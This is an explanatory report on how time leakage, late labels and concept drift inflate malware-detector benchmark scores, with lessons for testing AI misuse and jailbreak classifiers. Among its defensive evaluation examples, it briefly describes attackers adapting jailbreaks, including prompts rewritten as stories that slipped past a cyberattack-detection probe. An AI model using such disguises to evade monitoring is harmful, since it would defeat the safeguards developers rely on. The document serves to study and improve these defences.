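# Time leakage and unstable labels in malware benchmarks, and what they imply for testing AI misuse classifiers

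## How malware detectors and AI misuse classifiers are built and scored

Malware detectors and AI misuse classifiers are programs that sort items into harmful and harmless. A malware detector examines a file or a phone app and estimates whether it is malicious software. A misuse classifier examines the prompts people send to a language model, the model's answers, or the model's internal activity, and flags harmful use, such as a request for help with breaking into a computer network. Some misuse classifiers look specifically for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software because both have to stop known attacks and, ideally, some new ones.

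Developers train both kinds of classifier on labelled examples, then score them on a benchmark, a fixed collection of further examples whose labels they already have. The score is useful mainly for predicting how well the classifier will perform in use. In malware research, high scores have often failed to predict this, and *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) traces many inflated scores to the way researchers set up their tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," and AI developers now base large decisions on their own tests, including whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

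### From an item to a verdict

Drebin, a detector for Android apps, is old but simple enough to follow from end to end. As Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, describe it, the detector never runs the app. It unpacks the app and lists the permissions the app requests, the hardware it needs, the system functions its code calls and the network addresses in that code. Each entry is a feature. The researchers' collection of apps contained about 545,000 different features, so Drebin represents an app as a row of 545,000 ones and zeros, with a 1 for every feature the app has. Training then gives each feature *s* a weight *w*(*s*), positive if the feature points towards malware and negative if it points away. (The training method, a linear support vector machine, looks for the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin.) An app's score is the sum of the weights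 of the features it contains:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*(*s*), summed over every feature *s* in app *x*

Drebin flags the app if *f*(*x*) is greater than a threshold *t*.

FakeInstaller is a family of malicious apps that pose as popular ones and send text messages to premium-rate numbers owned by the attackers. The five features that counted most against it were a call that sends text messages (1.12), the permission to send them (0.84), the use of telephone hardware (0.57), a second, restricted messaging call (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). These add up to 3.55, and the app's other features raise or lower the total before Drebin compares it with *t*. A legitimate messaging app has several of the same features. Most of Drebin's false alarms were harmless apps that used text messaging and handled sensitive data.

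Newer detectors keep this sequence of file, features, score and threshold, but use richer features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) turns each file into 2,568 numbers that describe properties such as its headers, digital signature and text strings.

A misuse classifier takes text as input. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier of the same name, built at Meta. It is a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify conversations instead of taking part in them. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability the model gives to that first word is the score. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier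 should label the question "safe" and the answer "unsafe", under criminal planning.

A label on a prompt and a label on an answer are different targets, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. The two labels often differ. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), which covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven language models, at least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe.

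Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute. A probe takes less. It is a small classifier whose input is the activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google used their findings in the probes it now runs on Gemini. A probe also outputs a score, and a score above the threshold triggers a countermeasure.

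Choosing that threshold means deciding how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues picked the value that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on a separate set of validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic unrelated to security, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a harmless security question. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, based their thresholds on how many refusals Anthropic could tolerate. They set thresholds for several of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. That figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so it is roughly an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

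### Where samples and labels come from

Much of malware research depends on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a file and see the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. Each antivirus product, or engine, gives its own verdict, and VirusTotal only collects them. From the start, users got many opinions on a suspicious file, and antivirus companies got new malware to study. The companies also receive the scan results and use them to improve their products. The verdicts are useful evidence, but they are not independent, because one engine's verdict today can influence another's next week.

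Researchers who need large numbers of apps often get them from archives such as AndroZoo, which Kan and colleagues used. AndroZoo has more than 22.6 million Android apps from Google's store and other markets. Each app has a date, and many have VirusTotal results.

Researchers turn a list of verdicts into a single label by counting how many engines flagged the file. Arp and colleagues consulted ten engines and called an app malicious if at least two flagged it. Joyce and colleagues looked up each file within a day of its first submission to VirusTotal and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file malicious if five or more engines without known business ties flagged it in the most recent scan, and harmless if none did. They discarded the files in between, on which the engines disagreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but a detector in use has to judge those files too.

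AI has no equivalent of VirusTotal, so researchers assemble prompts from public collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 of them, with about 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts in such collections have mixed origins. For its open guard model of the same name, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) took some prompts from logs of real chatbot use and some from earlier datasets written by human annotators, and generated most of the rest with language models. It deliberately included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. "How to kill a Python process?" is this kind of prompt, because it contains a violent verb but asks how to stop a running program.

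The labels are just as mixed. Three people judged each item in WildGuard's test set, and the majority verdict became the label. Rao and colleagues labeled the much larger training set mainly with GPT-4, but used OpenAI's automatic moderation service for prompts from real chats. Such details are easily lost when others reuse a dataset. For example, *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guard model trained on the same data, calls those training labels human-annotated.

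Binary labels also hide how unsure human annotators were. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated each prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, with two uncertain grades in the middle. The researchers then merged the four grades into two, so a prompt the annotator was unsure about counts as much in training and scoring as an obvious one.

Sometimes the reference is another model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude, Anthropic's language model, assess each of its own conversations straight after answering. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, and it equals the share of real misuse caught only if that classifier is right. Zhang and colleagues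 also report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Those finds would count as false alarms if the reference had missed them too.

### What the scores measure

Once the examples have labels, scoring means counting correct and incorrect classifications. In its main result, Drebin detected 94% of malware and flagged 1% of harmless apps. For an invented test set of 10,000 apps, 500 of them malicious, those rates give the following counts.

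| | Malicious apps | Harmless apps |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 470 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,405 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags: 470 out of 500, or 94%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless apps that it flags: 95 out of 9,500, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Here the detector raised 565 flags and 470 were right, so precision is about 83%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

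F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 comes to about 0.88. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the few cases where it is most confident. Plain accuracy does not prevent this kind of problem, because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 95% of these apps. Precision and F1 also change with the base rate, the share of harmful items in the data, even when the classifier stays the same.

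All of these numbers are measured at a single threshold. Lowering that threshold makes the detector catch more malware but also raise more false alarms. A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under that curve. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

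A classifier can have a high AUC and still be useless. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt, and the other 99% score below every harmful prompt. The AUC is 0.99. But at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate below 1%, the classifier catches no harmful prompts, and the limits Cunningham and colleagues used were ten times stricter. For a classifier that screens all of a company's traffic, the detection rate at a stated, very low false positive rate is more informative than the AUC.

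### Random splits and their assumption

A classifier can memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on data held back from training, usually chosen at random. Arp and colleagues randomly assigned two thirds of their apps to training and one third to testing, repeated the draw ten times and averaged the results. Inan and colleagues randomly divided their 13,997 labelled prompts and answers, using three quarters for training and one quarter for evaluation. Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing, but never in the same round. The researcher cuts the data into, say, five equal parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once.

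These procedures are sound if training and test items are independent draws from a single unchanging source, an assumption statisticians call independent and identically distributed data. A random split makes this true within the benchmark, because shuffling gives both sets the same mixture of dates, malware families, writing styles and collection methods. The score is therefore a fair estimate of how the classifier would do on more data from the same source, but shuffling cannot ensure that items arriving after release will come from that source.

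Other ways of splitting the data test a classifier harder. Joyce and colleagues train on the first 52 weeks of their collection and test on the last 12. Fomin holds out entire datasets and finds that classifiers do markedly worse on them than cross-validation suggests. Kramár and colleagues use only test sets that differ in kind from the training data. For instance, they train on short prompts and test on prompts of hundreds of thousands of words.

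### Drift, changing labels and adaptive attackers

Concept drift is change over time in the data a classifier receives, whatever the cause. For example, programmers write new apps for new versions of Android, new malware families appear, and people find new uses for chatbots as they get used to them. Drift can ruin a classifier's performance even when nobody is trying to evade it. A researcher with dated samples can measure how much performance drops by training on the older samples and testing on the newer ones.

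An item's label can change even if the item does not. The EMBER2024 collection includes 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that enough engines flagged later for the researchers to label them malicious. Those files had been malicious all along. With prompts, the correct label may itself change, since a company can change which requests it permits. Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard to take its list of forbidden categories as input each time, partly so that users could adapt it to new policies.

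An adaptive attacker changes what they submit in response to the classifier under test. Anyone can use VirusTotal, so a malware author can check which engines flag a new file before releasing it. Cunningham and colleagues expect similar behaviour from people who write jailbreaks, who typically develop new attacks once a defence blocks the old ones. Such adaptation causes drift, but adaptation and drift call for different tests. Old data may well contain attackers' responses to earlier classifiers, but it cannot contain their responses to a classifier that did not yet exist, however carefully the researcher orders the samples by date.

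Piet and colleagues state that they let the mix of prompts and the share of jailbreaks change over time, but assume that each prompt's correct label stays fixed and that the attacker either doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it. Their results therefore concern only drift.

Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite known attack prompts as stories that hid the request. The probe they selected for most of their experiments missed about 9% of short attack prompts in their original wording and about 42% of the disguised ones. This is still a mild test of adaptation, because Gemini rewrote each prompt only once and got no feedback on whether the probe had flagged the result.

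## Malware detectors trained on samples from the future

Malicious apps come in families of close variants, such as FakeInstaller. A detector trained on one member of a family will usually recognise the others, and a random split puts at least one relative in the training set for nearly every test sample that has any. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the data in each round, so if a family has only two members in the collection, there is a 90% chance that the detector tested on one was trained on the other. With three members, the chance that at least one relative is in the training set is about 99%.

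Shuffling ignores dates, so the related sample in the training set may be newer than the test sample. When a malware family first appears, a detector in real use cannot have trained on samples of it. Training on newer samples is an example of time leakage, which means training on samples or labels that did not yet exist at the time the test represents.

New malware families are common. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, identified 635 families among Android apps from 2019, 259 of which had not appeared in any earlier year of their collection. In a time-ordered split, every training sample is older than every test sample, so a detector tested on 2019 would not have trained on any of those 259. A random split would put samples from most of them in the training set.

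### Cross-validation against a time-ordered split

Kan and colleagues measured the effect in their TESSERACT study by running the same detectors on the same collection of apps under different training and test splits. The collection contains 259,230 Android apps from AndroZoo, dated January 2014 to December 2018. About 10% are malicious, in line with estimates that 6% to 16% of Android apps are malware. The detectors were Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. To save computation, the researchers kept only the 10,000 features with the largest weights in a Drebin model trained on 2014 apps. The table gives F1 for each split.

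| Training and test apps | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation over all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The last row is the realistic one. Compared with cross-validation, Drebin lost 45% of its F1 and DeepDrebin lost 57%.

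Leakage does not account for all of that loss. In cross-validation, the detectors trained on nine tenths of the apps from all five years, while in the time-ordered test they trained on one year of apps and were not updated for the next four. A company that retrains its detector every year would care mostly about the first year after training, when Drebin's F1 averaged 0.72 and DeepDrebin's 0.69. These scores are still well below the cross-validation results, but by about 0.15 rather than 0.4 or more.

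A split by date also cannot show why a detector gets worse. *TIF* (2025), which presents a method for making detectors more stable over time, points out that such a split combines the effects of changes in Android's system functions, new malware families and shifts between app markets. New families are a good explanation for part of the gap, but Kan and colleagues' experiment does not measure how much.

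Most of Drebin's errors were missed malware. Over the four test years, it missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. In the first two years, its precision averaged 0.85 but its recall only 0.49. A company that tracked only complaints about false alarms could easily overlook this kind of decay. Kan and colleagues found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android figures are a poor guide to how much other detectors lose.

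### Two constraints on dates

Kan and colleagues state rules that a sound test has to follow. The ordering constraint is that training precedes testing. If *Tr* is the training set and *Ts* the test set, then

time(*s*) < time(*s*′) for every *s* in *Tr* and every *s*′ in *Ts*

Cross-validation breaks this constraint, and so does testing on apps both older and newer than the training apps. Detecting old malware is useful, but a detector trained on later variants of it should do this well, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the detector will handle new malware.

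The same-period constraint is that malicious and harmless apps come from the same stretch of time. The researcher divides the test period into slots of length Δ, for example one month. For the slot that starts at time *t*,

*t* ≤ time(*s*) < *t* + Δ for every test app *s* in the slot, malicious or harmless

The training data should follow the same rule. (A further constraint requires a realistic share of malware in the test set.)

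Researchers can easily break the same-period constraint by taking malware from one archive and harmless apps from another. Suppose the malicious training apps date from 2014 and the harmless ones from 2016. Many of the harmless apps will call system functions that Android introduced in 2015, and none of the malicious apps will. The detector can then separate the two classes by age without learning anything about malicious behaviour.

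In the table above, Drebin's F1 was lower with mismatched periods (0.30) than with matched ones (0.47), and DeepDrebin's hardly changed, although this shortcut might be expected to raise the score. In the 2019 conference version of the study that Kan and colleagues later extended, the same error did raise Drebin's F1, from 0.58 to 0.77. That version used 129,728 apps from three years.

The likely reason is that the effect depends on which dates the researcher combines. F1 rises if the malicious test apps are also older than the harmless ones, because judging by age then gives the right answers. It falls if the malicious test apps are recent enough to call the new functions, because the detector treats those calls as a sign of harmlessness. The score therefore partly measures how well the detector can guess an app's age, so even a low score is not a cautious estimate of real performance.

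Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, produced both outcomes with a different shortcut, the market an app came from. They trained Drebin on harmless apps from one group of markets and malicious apps from another. Its F1 was 0.90 on test apps split the same way, and 0.08 when they swapped the two groups of markets in the test set.

### Area Under Time

If a detector gets worse month by month, a single F1 for the whole test period hides the decline. Kan and colleagues therefore compute F1 separately for each month and summarise the curve with a measure they call Area Under Time, or AUT. If *f*(*k*) is the F1 in month *k* and the test lasts *N* months, then

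AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] ÷ 2, summed over *k* = 1, …, *N* − 1

Each term in the sum is the average of the values for two neighbouring months, which is the area under the straight line joining them. Dividing by *N* − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A detector whose F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months has an AUT of 0.617. This is the mean of the averages for neighbouring months, which are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45. A detector with the same four values in reverse order would also get 0.617, even though it is improving, and so would one that stayed at 0.617 throughout. AUT makes detectors easy to compare, but the monthly curve is still needed to show how performance changes over time.

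Over all 48 test months, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and DeepDrebin's 0.49, which is close to a tie. Shorter windows give different winners.

| Test period | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All 48 months | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A researcher would choose Drebin after testing only on 2015 data, but DeepDrebin after testing only on 2016 data. Over both years combined, DeepDrebin scored 0.64 and Drebin 0.61, though the paper also gives 0.62 for DeepDrebin.

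The choice of test period has already changed a published conclusion. The 2019 version tested on two years of apps and suggested that deep learning held up better over time than the older methods. After extending the test to four years, Kan and colleagues wrote that this claim "does not hold consistently".

The decline was also uneven. Drebin's quarterly AUT fell to 0.31 in early 2017, recovered to 0.55 by the third quarter of 2018, and then dropped to 0.14 in the last quarter.

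AUT can differ from a single F1 score for the whole period because it weights every month equally, no matter how many apps that month contains. For 2015 to 2018, Drebin has an AUT of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.47, while DeepDrebin has an AUT of 0.49 and an F1 of 0.36. DeepDrebin's larger gap makes its drop in F1 from 0.84 to 0.36 less certain than Drebin's drop from 0.85 to 0.47.

### Longer collections

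Haque and colleagues' LAMDA collection covers a longer period, with 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015, for which AndroZoo had no usable entries. The researchers trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a baseline test. They then tested the detectors on two later periods, 2016 to 2017 and 2018 to 2025. The results below are for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ± figures are standard deviations across years and repeated runs.

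| Test apps | F1 | Share of malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 ± 0.2 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 59.5 ± 28.2 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 47.2 ± 27.3 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As in TESSERACT, the detector failed by missing malware, while its false positive rate stayed low.

With a spread of about 28 points, the averages describe few individual years well. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. The age of the training data is clearly not the only thing that affects F1.

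Some of the decline in F1 comes from the shrinking share of malware in the later years. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps each year, to expose detectors to a wide range of malware families. They came close in the early years, but malware makes up 37% of the collection overall and very little of the later years. The collection has 794 malicious apps from 2024, and 23 malicious and 44,640 harmless apps from 2025. At a false positive rate of 1.3%, the harmless apps from 2025 would cause about 580 false alarms, so even a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps would have an F1 of about 7 out of 100. The average for 2018 to 2025 gives 2025 the same weight as 2020, which has 46,355 malicious apps.

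The share of malware missed does not depend on the class mix in this way, so its rise from 1.7% to 50.5% is better evidence of decay than the fall in F1. The figure for 2016 and 2017 is also more reliable, since both years have more than 20,000 malicious apps.

LAMDA's baseline contains a little time leakage. The detectors were trained on most of 2014, and part of the baseline test consists of apps from December 2013. Haque and colleagues also built the feature list from the training portions of every year, including those long after 2014. This probably makes little difference, because a detector cannot learn a useful weight for a feature that none of its training apps contain. But it shows how information from later years can enter a test even when researchers split the apps by date.

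Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) closed both gaps in *McNdroid*. Several of them had worked on LAMDA, and their new collection contains 858,859 apps from the same years. To test for drift, they train only on apps from 2013 and test on apps from three later periods (2014, 2016–2017 and 2018–2025). They build the feature list from the 2013 training data alone. The collection also includes a random 80–20 split that keeps the same share of malware in both parts, so anyone who quotes a McNdroid score needs to say which split it comes from.

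With features taken from the app's files, LightGBM's F1 on McNdroid was 91.6 for 2014, 40.3 for 2016 and 2017, and 35.7 for 2018 to 2025. McNdroid labels the 2014 test as if its apps came from the same source as the training data, but it is a proper time-ordered test. In TESSERACT, Drebin did much worse in its first year after training than LightGBM did in 2014. However, McNdroid contains a larger share of malware, which raises F1, so this gap does not show that apps changed more slowly in one period than in the other.

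Kamol and colleagues also recorded how each app behaved when it ran and which parts of its code called each other. When LightGBM used a combination of these kinds of information, its F1 for 2018 to 2025 rose to 47.9, higher than the 39.7 it reached for 2016 and 2017, so later apps are not always harder to classify.

All these tests leave the detector unchanged for years, which few companies would do. Kamol and colleagues therefore tried an existing method that selects up to 400 apps a month for labelling and retrains the detector on them. With features from the app's files, its F1 was 87.0 for 2016 and 2017 and 70.5 for 2018 to 2025. This detector differs in kind from LightGBM, so retraining may not explain the whole difference between their scores. The result also depends on having correct labels for the selected apps in time for each monthly update.

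### Lucky years and unreliable dates

Chow and colleagues accept TESSERACT's constraints but argue that they are not enough. They compared two Android collections that satisfy the constraints. One has the same size and period as the extended TESSERACT collection, and the other is APIGraph, which overlaps with it from 2014 to 2018. Detectors consistently scored higher on APIGraph. Drebin, trained on one year and tested on the next, averaged an AUT of 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on the other collection. The collections differ in their app markets, the kind of date they use, and how many antivirus engines had to flag an app before it counted as malicious.

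Results also vary within a collection depending on the year of the training data, an effect Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. The table shows one-year AUT on the collection that matches TESSERACT's. MalScan detects malware based on which functions in an app call each other.

| Training year and test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
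| 2015, 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2016, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

MalScan beat both rivals on the final split but came last on the other three, and was far behind on two of them. Someone who reported only the final split could truthfully say that MalScan won under a strict time-ordered test. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test with each year as the training year, and reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT. The same concern applies to TESSERACT's headline result, because every time-ordered figure in it comes from detectors trained on samples from 2014.

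Their other main objection is that the dates may be wrong. Many researchers date an app by when its code was last modified, as recorded in the app itself. Attackers can change that date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also keeps reappearing. To see how this affects a dataset, Chow and colleagues drew samples covering 2014 to 2018 from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019, and again as it stood in 2025. The two sets contained different mixes of malware families.

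The date VirusTotal first received an app is not a reliable way to date it. For malware that appeared on Google Play in 2023, the pattern of these dates matched the upload dates no better than randomly chosen later dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date the market published the app, because that is when a detector used by the market would first have to classify it. With any other date, a split can appear to place all the training apps before the test apps when some of them reached users later.

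### How common the errors are

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues audited 30 papers from the previous ten years of leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common errors, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the errors. Data snooping, which means training a model with information that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73% of the papers. Sampling bias, where the data does not represent the data the system will process in use, affected 90%.

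The 73% covers all data snooping, which includes time leakage but also trying out features or settings on the test set before the final evaluation, and cleaning the data with statistics computed from the test set. Only six of the 30 papers were about malware detection, and the reviewers chose papers to represent a range of topics, so the audit does not give a rate for malware research as a whole. It does show that experienced researchers make these errors. The 30 papers included Drebin, a project Arp had led, and the 2019 version of TESSERACT.

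The auditors also wrote to the researchers whose papers they had audited, and 49 replied. All agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the errors. When asked, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. Chow and colleagues surveyed Android malware datasets and found that 95% broke three or more of the team's recommendations. That standard is demanding, since some of the recommendations were new and the creators of older datasets could not have known them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of the field, still lists data-splitting mistakes as the most common defects in published detection work. One example is rescaling every feature using the whole dataset before splitting it, which passes information about the test samples into training.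 Researchers can avoid that mistake simply by splitting first, but no split lets them test for drift if the dataset has no dates.

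## Training labels that were not yet available

Time leakage can occur even when the samples are dated accurately, because each label has its own date. A file may have reached VirusTotal long before the test period, but the antivirus engines may have recognised it as malware only afterwards. If a researcher trains a detector on that later verdict, the detector uses information that did not exist when the test period began.

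Take five files and a detector that a company trains at the end of week 5. File E is a variant of file A.

| File | First submitted | Latest verdict at the end of week 5 | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Week 1 | Harmless | Malicious |
| B | Week 1 | Malicious | Malicious |
| C | Week 2 | Harmless | Harmless |
| D | Week 3 | Malicious (harmless until week 4) | Malicious |
| E | Week 6 | None | Malicious |

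The gold label is the best verdict available at the time of the study, often months after the file appeared. Engines found nothing when they scanned file A in week 1, but flagged it when they scanned it again in week 10.

A researcher who collects these files a year later sees only the gold labels. Training on A to D and testing on E satisfies the ordering constraint, and the detector will probably catch E because it has learned from A what this kind of malware looks like. But A was not labeled malicious until week 10, four weeks after E appeared. The company's detector would have trained on A as a harmless file, which is worse than not having A at all because it teaches the detector to let files like E through.

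Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, named the missing requirement temporal label consistency. With *Tr* and *Ts* again standing for the training and test sets, it adds a second condition to the ordering constraint:

labeltime(*s*) < time(*s*′) for every *s* in *Tr* and every *s*′ in *Ts*

Here labeltime(*s*) is the date of the verdict used in training. The condition does not apply to the labels on test files. These are used only to score the detector's answers, so they should be as accurate as possible, however late they arrive.

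File A also shows why it can be hard to say what a company could have known. Nobody scanned it between weeks 1 and 10, so some engines may already have been able to recognise it by week 5. A company that rescanned its whole collection before each retraining might have had the right label in time.

### Ordered files with late labels

Miller and colleagues measured the effect on 1.1 million distinct program files submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, about 1% of all submissions in that period. Their detector used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, much as Drebin does. The features described the file itself and its behavior when run in an isolated environment. The researchers trained the first model on the 2012 files. From January 2013, they retrained it every week on all earlier files and tested it on the following week's files.

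The gold labels came from the verdicts of 32 engines that appeared in nearly all scans, and a file counted as malicious if at least four of them flagged it. VirusTotal rescanned every file with fewer than ten flags in February and March 2015, at least eight months after the last file arrived. Files with ten or more flags were not rescanned because they were unlikely to drop below four.

They then compared ways of choosing the training files and labels, always scoring the detector against gold labels. The table gives the detection rate at two false positive rates.

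| Training files and labels | 0.5% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, gold labels | about 92% | 92% |
| Older files, gold labels at once | 91% | 92% |
| Older files, gold labels after one week | not reported | 84% |
| Older files, gold labels after four weeks | not reported | 80% |
| Older files, labels of the time | 72% | 76% |

At a 0.5% false positive rate, cross-validation inflated the detection rate by 20 percentage points. Putting the files in chronological order removed only one of those points. The other 19 came from training on gold labels that were not yet available. Even with the files in order, a test with gold labels gives a miss rate of 9%, when the real figure is 28%.

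Most of the wrong labels at the time marked new malware as harmless, as in the example. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five flags between the first and last scan, and only 0.25% lost that many.

At a 1% false positive rate, the labels on the newest files matter most. If gold labels arrive after one week, only files less than a week old still have their original labels. Correcting these as well raises detection from 84% to 92%, which is half of the 16-point gap. The newest files are probably the best guide to next week's malware, and engines have had the least time to examine them.

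Miller and colleagues treat the 80% and 84% as upper limits on what frequent rescanning could achieve, because they assumed that every label would be correct after four weeks or one week. Some malware goes unrecognised for much longer. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020), a review of the field, reports that antivirus labels may not settle until 20 or 30 days after a new threat appears, which would make the four-week figure more realistic.

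Part of the 19 points may come from repeat submissions. The researchers kept these in the data so that common files would count for more, as they do in VirusTotal's real traffic. The detector can therefore be tested on a file that it trained on, with its gold label, the week before. The published comparison does not separate repeats from files that were new to the detector, so the effect on new files alone could be smaller.

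### Correcting a few labels

Human review can improve training labels before the engines update theirs. Miller and colleagues simulated an analyst who corrected some training labels before each weekly model update. The analyst reviewed files that the engines had not recognised as malware but that the current model scored as suspicious. With an average of ten reviews a day, detection at a 0.5% false positive rate rose from 72% to 77%. With 80 a day it reached 89%, close to the 91% achieved with gold labels for all the training data.

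The collection gained about 1,200 distinct files a day on average, so 80 reviews covered roughly 7% of a day's files. Most of the damage evidently came from fairly few wrong labels, and the model could help find them. But a large antivirus company receives hundreds of thousands of files a day and might need many more reviews to get the same benefit.

The simulated analyst was also unrealistically accurate, because its "reviews" were the gold labels, revealed early. When the researchers made the analyst miss 10% of malware and wrongly label 5% of harmless files as malware, detection fell from 89% to 82%, which was still ten points higher than with no analyst.

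### Why other studies find that order matters more

These results seem to contradict TESSERACT, in which Kan and colleagues found that Drebin's F1 was 0.85 in cross-validation but averaged only 0.50 across the months of a time-ordered test. The main difference is that TESSERACT never updated Drebin during the four test years, while Miller and colleagues retrained their detector every week. Shuffling their files added little information about new malware, because weekly retraining already supplied most of it.

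Kan and colleagues' own data support this explanation. When they retrained every month on all earlier apps, AUT over the four years rose from 0.50 to 0.79 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.82 for DeepDrebin. The higher scores are close to the detectors' F1 in cross-validation, although the two measures are not strictly comparable. Some of the disagreement may also come from the difference in platform, since one study used Android apps and the other mostly Windows programs, and Kan and colleagues found less drift on Windows.

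The monthly retraining used labels that would not have been available at the time. Kan and colleagues considered their labels reliable because Miller and colleagues had found that VirusTotal verdicts settle after about a year. That is a good reason to trust the labels for scoring, but a company retraining in February 2015 would not have had settled verdicts on apps from January 2015. Kan and colleagues describe 0.79 and 0.82 as upper bounds because few companies could afford to label about 201,000 apps. Late labels are a second reason to treat these figures as upper bounds, though nobody has measured how much they raise them.

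The order of the samples matters most for a detector that goes years without an update. When developers update a detector often, the age of the labels can matter more. A test that orders the samples correctly but ignores the age of the labels may give a fair estimate of a rarely updated detector's performance and still badly overestimate that of a frequently updated one.

### The cost of waiting

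Miller and colleagues tested label delays of one and four weeks. Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, simulated a wider range of delays using the apps from the original Drebin study. They arranged the apps by date into 250 batches of 500 and retrained the detector whenever its errors suggested that the data had drifted. Measuring those errors requires correct labels, so late labels postpone retraining and also degrade the training data.

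The study measures harm as exposure, which adds one for every batch period in which a malicious app stays undetected. Exposure rose by 50% when labels arrived 81 periods late with one method of detecting drift, and 61 periods late with another. With longer delays, users were as exposed as if the company had never retrained the detector.

Delays can build up even when labelling a single app is quick. In another of Botacin and Gomes's simulations, apps waited in a queue for a slower and more accurate analysis. When the analysis could handle 90% of the apps arriving in each period, the effect on exposure was about the same as that of an 11-period delay. At 50% capacity, it was equivalent to a 51-period delay. These results cannot be converted into the detection rates that Miller and colleagues report, because the periods have no fixed length in days and exposure counts the same missed app repeatedly.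 They still show that a realistic test should account for labelling capacity. According to Botacin and Gomes, most studies assume that labels arrive immediately.

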